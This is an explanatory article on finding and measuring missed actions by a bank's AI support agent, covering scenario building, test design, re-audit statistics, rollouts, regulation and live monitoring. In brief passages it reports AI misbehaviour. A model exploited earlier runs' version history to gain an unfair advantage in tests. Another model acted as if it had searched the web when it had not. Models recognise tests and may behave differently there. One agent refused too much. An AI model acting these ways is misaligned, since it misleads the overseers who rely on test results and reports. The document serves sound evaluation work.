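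hamel.dev also recommends looking for the simplest version that still fails. In this case, a customer who wrote only "the £79 to Brightwell wasn't me" would probably get a handover, so the developers have to keep the request for a higher limit. *VERSE* (2026), a study of automatic repairs to coding agents, applies a stricter version of this principle. It accepts a shortened failed run only if the replay fails the same tests as the full run.

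Next, the developers remove personal data by replacing Brightwell with an invented merchant, "Fernhill", and changing the amount to £84 and the holiday destination to Portugal. They keep the casual tone and the remark's position in the message, since these may be why the agent overlooked it. According to hamel.dev, redaction software can miss sensitive details, and the edits can remove the behaviour that the team wants to test. So a person has to read the result, and the developers have to check that the agent still fails.

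The developers then rebuild the tools and their state. The test account needs the Fernhill payment, the old card limit and an ordinary-looking history, and the fraud queue has to be open. The simplest way to replace a tool is to return its recorded response, which also keeps the test from changing a real customer's limit. But recordings don't cover calls that the agent didn't make in the original session, such as the handover, so the bank also needs a working copy of the queue. To test the copy, the developers can replay a session in which the agent handed the customer over correctly. If the replay fails, the copy may be wrong. *VERSE* similarly replays each successful run unchanged before introducing a fault.

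Every run has to start from a fresh copy. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

One conversation is a weak basis for a test, so the developers vary the wording and circumstances. hamel.dev suggests listing the ways cases can differ and writing about 20 combinations by hand before asking a model for more. The bank could vary what the customer mainly wants, how directly they report the payment, and whether the report comes before or after the main request. Four requests, three levels of directness and two positions give 24 combinations. Invented variants help test a known weakness, but they can't show how common it is.

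The pass rule comes from the handover rule: the session must be in the fraud team's queue by the agent's second reply. A program can check this without reading what the agent wrote. Two fraud specialists should independently reach the same verdict on the scenario, as with the handover rule. Mistakes in pass rules can change scores a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench test, partly because "96.12" was marked wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed several such faults and gave the agent more freedom in how it worked, the score rose to 95%.

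A developer proves that the agent can pass by writing a short script that makes the correct handover in the copied environment. If this script fails the pass rule, the scenario is broken. A second script that only raises the limit should fail. Anthropic says that when a strong model fails many attempts and passes none, the cause is usually a faulty test.

### How many runs?

Finally, the developers run the scenario on the unfixed agent to confirm that the agent fails. They have to do this several times, because the agent's behavior varies between runs. If it misses this kind of report 30% of the time, it has a 34% chance (0.7³) of passing three runs in a row, and the developers might then wrongly conclude that the scenario doesn't reproduce the problem. The chance of passing ten runs in a row is only about 3%.

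*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. The researchers introduced known defects into airline and shop agents and checked whether automatically generated tests detected them. In one comparison on airline tasks, the defective agent's pass rate was 43 percentage points below the original's when each task was run once, but only 14 points below when each was run three times. The defective agent still passed no tasks, but the original had passed two of its three successful tasks by luck.

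*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 10 to 50 runs for tests of a whole agent, and advises teams to redesign any test that passes 40% to 60% of the time. The second recommendation doesn't suit scenarios built from misses. If the unfixed agent passes the Fernhill scenario in 9 of 20 runs, the scenario may accurately reflect an agent that overlooks such reports about half the time. The developers should read the runs before they decide to redesign the test.

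### Test both directions

Anthropic learned from Claude's web search that tests should cover both cases where the model should act and cases where it should not. The team wanted to stop the model from searching needlessly without losing its ability to do thorough research. It wrote tests in which the model should search, such as finding the weather, and others in which it should answer from memory, such as "who founded Apple?" Finding a balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompt and the tests. Anthropic gives no figures for needless or missed searches, but its account shows that fixing one can easily cause the other.

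The most useful "should not act" cases closely resemble the "should act" cases. agent-exam is a program that tests whether agents open the right skills. Its documentation, *Trigger evals*, advises against filler such as "what's the weather?", which would never open the skill. It suggests starting with three to five cases of each kind. The bank can make near-identical pairs by changing only a few words.

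| The agent should hand over | The agent should not hand over |
|---|---|
| "Ignore the £84 to Fernhill, that wasn't me, I'll sort it when I'm back." | "Ignore the £84 to Fernhill, that was me, I'll sort the receipt when I'm back." |
| "Please send me a new card. There's also a £35 game purchase I didn't make." | "Please send me a new card. There's also a £35 game purchase I made by mistake." |
| "I've moved house. Also, I don't recognise Norvale Ltd." | "I've moved house. Also, I've worked out what Norvale Ltd was." |

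An agent that hands everybody over would pass half of these scenarios but no complete pair, so the bank should report how many pairs the agent passes, along with separate results for each side.

Writing the second column can also reveal faults in the rule. Suppose a customer writes, "My daughter has been using my card for taxis, I gave it to her." The bank's rule requires a handover whenever a customer thinks someone else has used their card, so it requires one here, although there is no fraud. The bank has to add "without permission" to the rule before it can use this as a "should not act" case.

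*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* includes a defect of this kind. When the researchers forced an airline agent to transfer more often, the share of hand-written conversations with a transfer rose from 36% to 84%. The generated tests had no category for this change in behaviour. Another defect removed a clause that had made the agent refuse too much, so the agent got better at the affected tasks. An overall score combines such accidental improvements with the damage from other defects, and the two can cancel out.

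Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool that compares a skill's description with sample prompts and suggests edits to reduce two errors, failing to open the skill when it's needed and opening it when it isn't. Anthropic reports better results for five of six public skills but doesn't say how much better.

### What Zapier and Descript did

Zapier and the video-editing company Descript have described how they turn real sessions into tests, but neither reports how many repeat failures the tests prevented.

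Zapier's customers describe a business process, and an agent then carries it out. According to Wilinski and Balocco, the company records traces in the same format that its software uses, so that a failed run can supply a test's inputs and expected outputs. They recommend letting people turn a failure into a test with a single click. Most of Zapier's early tests checked only the agent's next step, and they overfitted to the model whose sessions they came from. Newer, stronger models scored worse than that model on these tests because they reached the same goals by different routes.

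Zapier then began letting the agent finish the whole task in a synthetic copy of the user's environment, so that a test wouldn't resend a customer's email. Such a test can take up to an hour. For some cases, a person also writes specific criteria for a model judge, such as whether the agent retried after a calendar error. The company still uses next-step tests to reproduce particular failures. The bank can use them for handovers too, since the handover itself is required, as long as the tests accept a handover on either of the two permitted replies.

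Descript's agent, Underlord, edits videos on request. Anthropic's guide says Descript moved from grading by hand to model judges, with criteria from the product team and regular checks by people. Descript runs one set of tests to measure quality and another to catch old problems that return. *Descript brings creative taste to agentic video editing with Claude*, an Anthropic customer story, adds that Descript compared models on more than 100 cases from real user requests, most of them difficult. In the summary of their talk, *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, Descript speakers Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) report getting results in under six hours for each change of model, and say that signs of user dissatisfaction now guide the work.

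Descript found that users got much angrier when the agent did too much than when its work didn't quite suit their taste. At the bank, a missed fraud report probably does more harm than a needless handover, so each company has to decide how to weigh the two errors. The customer story is marketing for Claude, which Anthropic sells to Descript.

### Does a replayed session match real use?

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the predictions with what happened after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations.

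For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replaying ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The researchers also tested prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, which are similar to scenarios built from known misses. On the types that both methods covered, replay was right 92% of the time and these prompts 54%, close to chance. Although these results concern misbehaviour such as producing forbidden content, they are a good reason not to treat a scenario pass rate as an estimate of the miss rate.

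The largest error was for a missed action, in which a model sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error for any type of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though the conversations came from an older model. The bank should therefore worry more about copying its tools accurately than about an older agent having written the first half of the conversation.

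Tools are difficult to simulate when their responses depend on outside systems. For coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had a language model simulate the tools. Another model then compared a real and a simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulating model received the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

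Copies also go out of date, for example when the bank renames a tool or customers start reporting a new scam. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 when they replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. OpenAI explains in a blog post on the work that older conversations may not bring out the same failures, or may bring them out at different rates. The bank should add scenarios from each new audit and rerun its known-good session whenever a tool changes.

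Models may also recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete sessions and asked it which were tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called *solution.py*. Replayed conversations were much harder to identify. GPT-5.2 labelled them as tests at most 2.6 times as often as real ones.

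Recognising a test does no harm unless the model then behaves differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that test results may then no longer reflect behaviour in real use. For example, an agent that suspects a test might check a customer's message for fraud more carefully, then miss the same words in a live chat. To find the clues that reveal a test, the bank can mix scenario runs with real sessions and ask a model to tell them apart. Both the AISI study and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compare test runs with real sessions on the same task. Otherwise, a model might identify the tests by their unusual subject matter rather than by faults in the copied environment.

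### Scenarios the developers don't see

Tests help stop known failures from returning, as Wu found with the checks he added after incidents. But developers who keep adjusting the agent until it passes the same scenarios may teach it little beyond those scenarios. If they added "watch for payments to merchants the customer disowns while changing a card limit" to the instructions, for example, the agent would pass the Fernhill scenario but still miss the taxi rides.

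**Held-out scenarios** are test cases that developers don't see while working on a fix. hamel.dev recommends a similar split for tuning judges, because every result used to guide a change reveals something about the underlying examples. With 40 pairs, the bank could show the developers 25 and keep 15 for a final check before release. All variants of one original session have to go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the held-out scenarios would differ from the visible ones only in a merchant's name.

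The bank can make the check harder by holding out one kind of request. For example, the developers could see reports mentioned alongside limit increases and new cards, but none alongside changes of address. The held-out scenarios would then show whether the fix works beyond the situations the developers practised on. A different person should write some of these scenarios, preferably from real sessions. agent-exam warns that twenty prompts by one author tend to sound alike, so an agent may do well on that author's style and badly on other people's.

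A held-out scenario loses its value once the developers have studied why the agent failed it. The bank can then move it to the visible set and replace it with one from the next audit. When the agent passes a scenario consistently, Anthropic recommends keeping it as a regression test, which should pass almost every time. hamel.dev more readily suggests running such tests less often or retiring them, especially if they need an expensive judge. The bank only has to look in the fraud queue to see whether the agent passed, so it can keep most of its scenarios.

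## How is a fix checked, and how often is the audit repeated?

The bank's developers have repaired the handover tool and rewritten the agent's instructions so that it looks for fraud reports in every message. The new version passes all the scenarios the developers could see and nearly all the held-out ones. The bank still has to find out whether the agent misses fewer fraud reports from real customers, and decide when to check again. It can use standard statistics to calculate how many sessions the comparison needs. Advice on how often to audit comes from practitioners, and nobody seems to have tested it experimentally.

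### Why passing the scenarios is not enough

The scenarios cover only patterns the auditors have already found. In the bank's first audit, reports mentioned in passing accounted for about 220 of the estimated 752 misses, and the broken handover tool for about 80. If the new version eliminated both problems, 452 misses would remain and the miss rate would fall from 36% to 22%. The pass rate on the scenarios could rise from almost nothing to 100% even if the new version didn't help customers who report fraud in Polish.

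The real improvement could also be smaller, because customers use words that aren't in any scenario. In OpenAI's replay study, prompts built from past failures were little better than chance at predicting the direction of change in live use.

Once the agent passes all the scenarios, they can't measure further progress. Anthropic calls this saturation and notes that a test with a 100% pass rate can still reveal a relapse.

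### What a re-audit has to keep the same

For the re-audit, the bank draws new sessions from the weeks after the release and compares their miss rate with September's. The comparison is fair only if the bank measures both periods the same way.

Audits before and after a fix have to use the same rule. Suppose the bank decides that any question about a payment counts as a fraud report unless the customer confirms that the payment is theirs. If this makes a handover due in 300 more of September's sessions, and the agent missed 240 of them, September's miss rate rises from 36% to 41% even though the agent hasn't changed. Comparing September under the old rule with November under the new one would hide part of any improvement, so the reviewers have to judge September's sample again under the new rule. If the bank has deleted those conversations, it can judge November's sessions under both rules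 and compare the two months under the old one.

The sampling design also has to stay the same. The bank should draw randomly from every group, weight the results, and treat unclear sessions and repeat customers as it did before. The bank can still use a better screen, because the weights account for the new group sizes.

Finally, the reviewers shouldn't know which period a session comes from. Those who worked on the fix may want it to succeed, and reviewers' standards can shift between audits even if the rule doesn't. The bank can remove dates and version numbers, mix September's sessions with November's, and have the reviewers judge them all from scratch. If that is too much work, they can re-read 100 of September's sessions to check whether their standards have changed. The agent's new phrasing may still reveal the period, which is another reason to show sessions one message at a time.

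hamel.dev accepts that scores from a changing set of tests may not be comparable over time, and suggests following product measures such as customer turnover as well. Turnover is too crude a measure for missed handovers, so the bank would do better to follow the number of people who phone about fraud soon after using the chat.

### How many sessions the comparison needs

Suppose the bank hopes to reduce the miss rate from 36% to 20%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% **power**), and at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none (the 5% **significance level**). The number of due sessions it needs in each period is approximately

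*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new miss rates, and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and significance level. For the bank, this is 7.85 × (0.2304 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0256, or about 120. Only 4.2% of sessions are due, so a simple random sample would have to include about 2,850 sessions from each period.

Smaller improvements take much more reading to detect.

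| Miss rate falls from 36% to | Due sessions needed per period | Random sessions needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 37 | about 880 |
| 20% | about 120 | about 2,850 |
| 25% | about 270 | about 6,450 |
| 30% | about 960 | about 22,900 |

The stratified design reduces the number of sessions the bank has to read. If the bank divides the reading among its three groups by the Neyman rule, roughly 1,100 sessions per period should be enough to detect a fall to 20%. With the original 900, split equally, it would detect the fall only a little more than half the time. Both figures are rough because they depend on how many misses remain in the large "unlikely" group.

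Even a clear result leaves the size of the improvement uncertain. If a random sample contained 43 misses in 120 due sessions before the fix and 24 in 120 afterwards, the miss rate would have fallen by an estimated 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 27. The bank could be fairly confident that the rate had fallen, but not that it had nearly halved.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the fix failed. With 30 due sessions in each period, the bank would usually fail to detect a fall from 36% to 20%.

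### When more handovers cancel the gain

An agent can lower its miss rate by handing over more people of every kind. Suppose the bank's fraud team can handle 2,000 chats a month and takes them without knowing which are real fraud reports.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 750 | 420 |
| Miss rate | 36% | 20% |
| Correct handovers | 1,350 | 1,680 |
| Undue handovers | 150 | 1,200 |
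| Chats sent to the fraud team | 1,500 | 2,880 |
| Real reports the team deals with | 1,350 | about 1,170 |

The miss rate has fallen as planned, but the fraud team now helps about 180 fewer people with real reports because needless chats take up much of its time. The share of not-due sessions that the agent hands over has risen only from 0.3% to 2.5%, but across about 47,900 such sessions, that adds about 1,050 needless chats.

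Even if the team had enough staff for everyone, the bank would have to weigh the two errors against each other. If it considers one missed report as bad as five needless handovers, preventing 330 misses is worth at most 1,650 extra needless handovers. The bank should set such a limit before the release, when nobody has a good result to defend yet.

### Falls that the fix did not cause

The miss rate can also fall because customers send a different mix of reports. Suppose the bank sends out a warning about card fraud, and 2,000 more people write "I want to report fraud". The agent misses only 5% of these easy cases. The overall miss rate falls from 36% to 21% (852 of 4,102), although the agent is no better and misses 100 more people. To account for this, the bank can compare the miss rate for each kind of report separately, or calculate what November's miss rate would have been with September's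 mix of reports.

Customers may also give up on the agent. If people whose reports it missed in September phone the bank instead in November, the hardest cases disappear from the chat records and the miss rate falls. A drop in the number of due sessions is therefore worth investigating even when the miss rate looks good.

A model update in the same period makes it hard to tell what helped. If the vendor replaces the model in the week the bank changes its instructions, the new model may have caused the whole improvement or cancelled part of it. The best way to avoid this problem is to change one thing at a time. When that isn't possible, the developers can run the scenarios on the old and new models, each with the old and new instructions. They will then know whether the instructions help on each model, but not how much each change affected live sessions.

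**Regression to the mean** is the tendency of an unusually high number to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose the auditors track ten patterns, each of which appears in an average of four sampled misses a month. By chance alone, the highest of the ten counts in a given month will average about seven. If the developers choose to fix that pattern because its count was the highest, they can expect the count to fall to about four the next month, a drop of more than 40%, even if the fix does nothing.

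The bank can take a second sample after choosing the pattern but before releasing the fix, and use only that sample as the baseline. If the repair is urgent, for example because customers are losing money to a broken tool, the bank should make it at once and accept a less certain estimate of the benefit.

### Releasing the fix to some customers first

A **staged rollout** gives the new version to a small share of customers and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. If the bank chooses those customers at random and keeps the rest on the old version for a while, the rest form a comparison group. Both groups face the same fraud warnings and scams, and both get any model update from the vendor, so these influences can't explain a difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce.

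Anthropic lists this control over outside influences as an advantage of A/B tests, which compare two versions on real traffic. But these tests take days or weeks, need enough traffic, and reveal little about why a result changed unless somebody reads the transcripts, which is part of an audit.

The size of each stage limits what the bank can learn from it. If 5% of customers get the new version, they have about 2,500 sessions a month, of which about 105 are due. The bank could quickly spot a serious failure, such as a tenfold rise in handovers, but even reading every session wouldn't give it the 120 due sessions it needs. At 10%, about 210 of 5,000 sessions would be due, so a random sample of 2,850 would be enough.

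The bank should assign each customer, rather than each session, to one version, because someone who tries again after a missed report might otherwise get both. Both groups also share the fraud queue. If the new version fills it with unnecessary handovers, customers on the old version will find it closed too, and the comparison will understate the damage.

Random assignment isn't always possible. If the bank has to release the fix in one country first, it can compare the change in the miss rate there with the change in a country that doesn't have the fix yet. If the rate falls from 36% to 20% in the first country and from 35% to 29% in the second, about 10 points of the 16-point drop are probably due to the fix, provided that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend.

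The bank should also decide in advance when to calculate the result. If it tests the difference at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false success rises to about 14%.

Keeping a comparison group leaves some customers with an agent known to miss fraud reports. The bank can limit the harm by keeping the trial short and having staff check the old version's payment chats daily, as long as they record the agent's misses before stepping in.

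### Weekly or monthly samples

Audits also have to find problems that nobody has noticed yet. If a pattern of misses occurs in a share *p* of all sessions, the chance that a random sample of *n* sessions contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a pattern in 0.5% of sessions, the chance is 63% with 200 sessions and 98% with 800.

The bank could read 200 sessions every week or 800 at the end of every four weeks. The amount of reading is the same, but the weekly reviewers have several chances to find the pattern early.

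| Sessions read so far | At least one case | At least three cases |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (week 1) | 63% | 8% |
| 400 (week 2) | 87% | 32% |
| 600 (week 3) | 95% | 58% |
| 800 (week 4) | 98% | 76% |

Reviewers who wait until the end of the fourth week have the chances shown in the last row, but they cannot catch the pattern any earlier. At the bank, such a pattern causes about 250 misses a month, so each week of delay means about 60 more misses. Weekly reading has no advantage if the pattern begins only in the fourth week, because both schedules then have a 63% chance of catching it by the end of that week.

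The third column matters because the bank normally requires three misses from different customers before it calls them a pattern. A weekly batch will rarely contain three, so reviewers have to add each miss to a shared log and look at several weeks together.

A weekly batch has about eight due sessions, which is also too few to estimate a miss rate. The bank can use the weekly batches to find problems and run a larger stratified audit when it needs a rate. Each round takes time to prepare, whatever its size, which is a reason not to split the reading into daily batches of 30.

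### Events that should trigger an audit

Some changes can raise the miss rate overnight, and the bank shouldn't wait for the next date in the calendar to check them.

| Event | How it could cause misses | Sessions to read first |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It follows the old instructions differently | A fresh sample from every group |
| New instructions | A line about one action draws attention away from another | Sessions involving both actions |
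| New tool or skill | The agent picks it instead of a handover, or overlooks an older one | Sessions in which the agent used it |
| New user group | Customers report fraud in another language or in unfamiliar words | A separate random sample of that group |

A new model calls for the fullest check. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has separate guidance for individual models and a section on moving prompts from earlier generations. The differences it lists for Anthropic's newest models include how they finish long tasks, handle approvals and report progress to users, all of which could affect whether an agent takes an expected action.

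Old instructions can also become a burden. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* explains that the company once needed certain constraints to prevent the worst outcomes, but has since been able to delete many of them and rely on the model's judgement. The bank may still need its handover instruction, however. A developer who tidies up the prompt for a new model may remove the line that fixed last year's misses, so the bank should run its old scenarios before the change and audit live sessions after it.

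### What practitioners advise

Anthropic recommends sorting through user feedback constantly, reading a sample of transcripts every week, and investigating further when necessary. It doesn't specify how many transcripts to read.

hamel.dev gives numbers. Husain and Shankar recommend a new round of error analysis after any new feature, prompt update, change of model or major bug fix, and also after incidents, surges in complaints or unexplained changes in a metric. The review cycles they have seen typically last two to four weeks, and they suggest reading at least 100 new sessions in each. New systems need weekly analysis until the kinds of failure stop changing, while monthly may be enough for mature ones.

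A random batch of 100 sessions has a 39% chance of including a pattern that occurs in 0.5% of sessions, so teams that review batches of this size may need several cycles to find failures this rare.

Husain and Shankar recommend reading 10 to 20 sessions a week between the main reviews, especially very long conversations, repeated attempts and sessions flagged by automatic monitoring. To find missed handovers, the bank would do better to spend part of this time on short chats that mention a payment.

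Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, has published a way to decide how much monitoring an agent needs. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from September 2025, considers three factors:

- **Stakes:** how serious a failure could be
- **Reversibility:** how easily someone can undo it
- **Affordances:** what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions

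The framework concerns live monitoring, but the first two factors also help set an audit schedule. A missed fraud report has high stakes, and the bank may be unable to recover the money a week later. A missed offer to summarise a long article is trivial, and the user can ask for a summary.

Affordances are a less reliable guide to missed actions. Having few powers limits the damage an agent can do by acting, but it can still do great damage by failing to act if it is the only way to reach the fraud team. The bank should also consider how many people an agent serves, which isn't one of the three factors, because the same miss rate harms more people on a busier service.

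### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep monitoring them after release. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. The bank's support agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk just because it answers customers and passes on fraud reports.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and follow a written plan. Article 72 sets no interval for reviews and doesn't mention omissions. A missed action could count as poor performance, but the article doesn't require providers to look for sessions in which the system should have acted but didn't.

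*EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that this year's amendments removed the Commission's duty to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. Providers must still have a plan. The Commission must now publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, which may provide more detail.

The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The date for regulated products was originally 2 August 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows.

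The start date of the monitoring duty is less clear. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended provision on dates, which postpones the sections that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements. The chapter containing Article 72 isn't among the exceptions, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the monitoring must check compliance with the postponed requirements, so the duty probably has little practical effect until they apply. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

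In the United States, the NIST report by Rao and colleagues sets no requirements and leaves the timing of monitoring open. Workshop participants asked how often to monitor, whether dates or events should determine the timing, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report also leaves open when re-evaluation should stop. Its six categories of monitoring don't include omissions, though a missed handover would fit under "functionality", which covers whether a system still works as intended.

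Rao and colleagues also point to missing performance baselines and a lack of reliable correct answers for live data. The bank had both problems before its first audit.

### Does live monitoring make audits unnecessary?

An audit may discover a missed fraud report weeks after the money is gone. A live monitor could check each reply before the customer sees it and alert the fraud team while there is still time. Partnership on AI argues for such monitoring because agents act directly on the world and early detection can stop one failure from causing others. This argument is strong when a mistake can't be undone.

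Monitoring is a weaker argument against audits, because the monitor also has to recognise that a handover is due. If the bank's monitor catches 60% of the agent's misses, the miss rate of the whole system falls from 36% to about 14%, but the bank can measure that 60% only by having people read a random sample that includes sessions the monitor let through. Automatic detectors also raise many false alarms when misses are rare, so a monitor that stops every suspicious reply could overwhelm the fraud team. Partnership on AI itself warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures, and recommends several layers of control.

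Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that restrictions on agents work only for failures that people can predict, and that monitoring exists for the rest. A monitor that looks for anything unusual can catch some of those other failures, but the session of a customer about to move money to a scammer's "safe account" may look ordinary. A monitor that checks for handovers under the bank's rule won't stop the transfer either, because the rule doesn't cover this case. Someone reading sessions without a checklist could notice that the model gave no warning, and the bank could then add a check for that warning to its live monitoring.

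Monitoring and auditing also depend on the same records. Partnership on AI's report *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* finds that current agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records companies need to monitor agents. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats real-time monitoring, steering the agent while it works, and auditing after the event as separate practices. At the bank, the live monitor would protect today's customers, and the audit would measure how well the agent and the monitor work together.

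### Is the cost worth it?

Participants in the NIST workshops said comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially when it involves people, and Rao and colleagues report that some companies may avoid it for that reason. Good reviewers are also hard to hire and take time to train. Husain and Shankar found that error analysis and evaluation took 60% to 80% of development time in their own projects, though that includes much more than audits.

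For a basic review, hamel.dev recommends spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. Reading whole sessions one message at a time takes longer. If each session takes three minutes, the bank's first audit of 900 sessions takes 45 hours and the re-audit of 1,100 takes 55. Having a second person read one session in five adds 20 hours. At £40 an hour, the 120 hours cost £4,800. If the fix prevents 330 misses a month, that is about £15 per miss prevented in the first month, not counting the developers' work.

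Srikumar adds that the cybersecurity industry found monitoring more expensive to build after a breach than before one. She gives no figures, but the bank would struggle to reconstruct traces it had never stored.

A small company with 500 sessions a month and the same share of due sessions would have only 21 due sessions a month, so it would need almost six months on each side of a fix to collect 120. By then the model and the customers would probably have changed. The company could still read a few dozen sessions a week and fix the problems it finds, but for an action as important as a fraud handover, it would do better to give customers a button that connects them to a person without waiting for the agent to decide.
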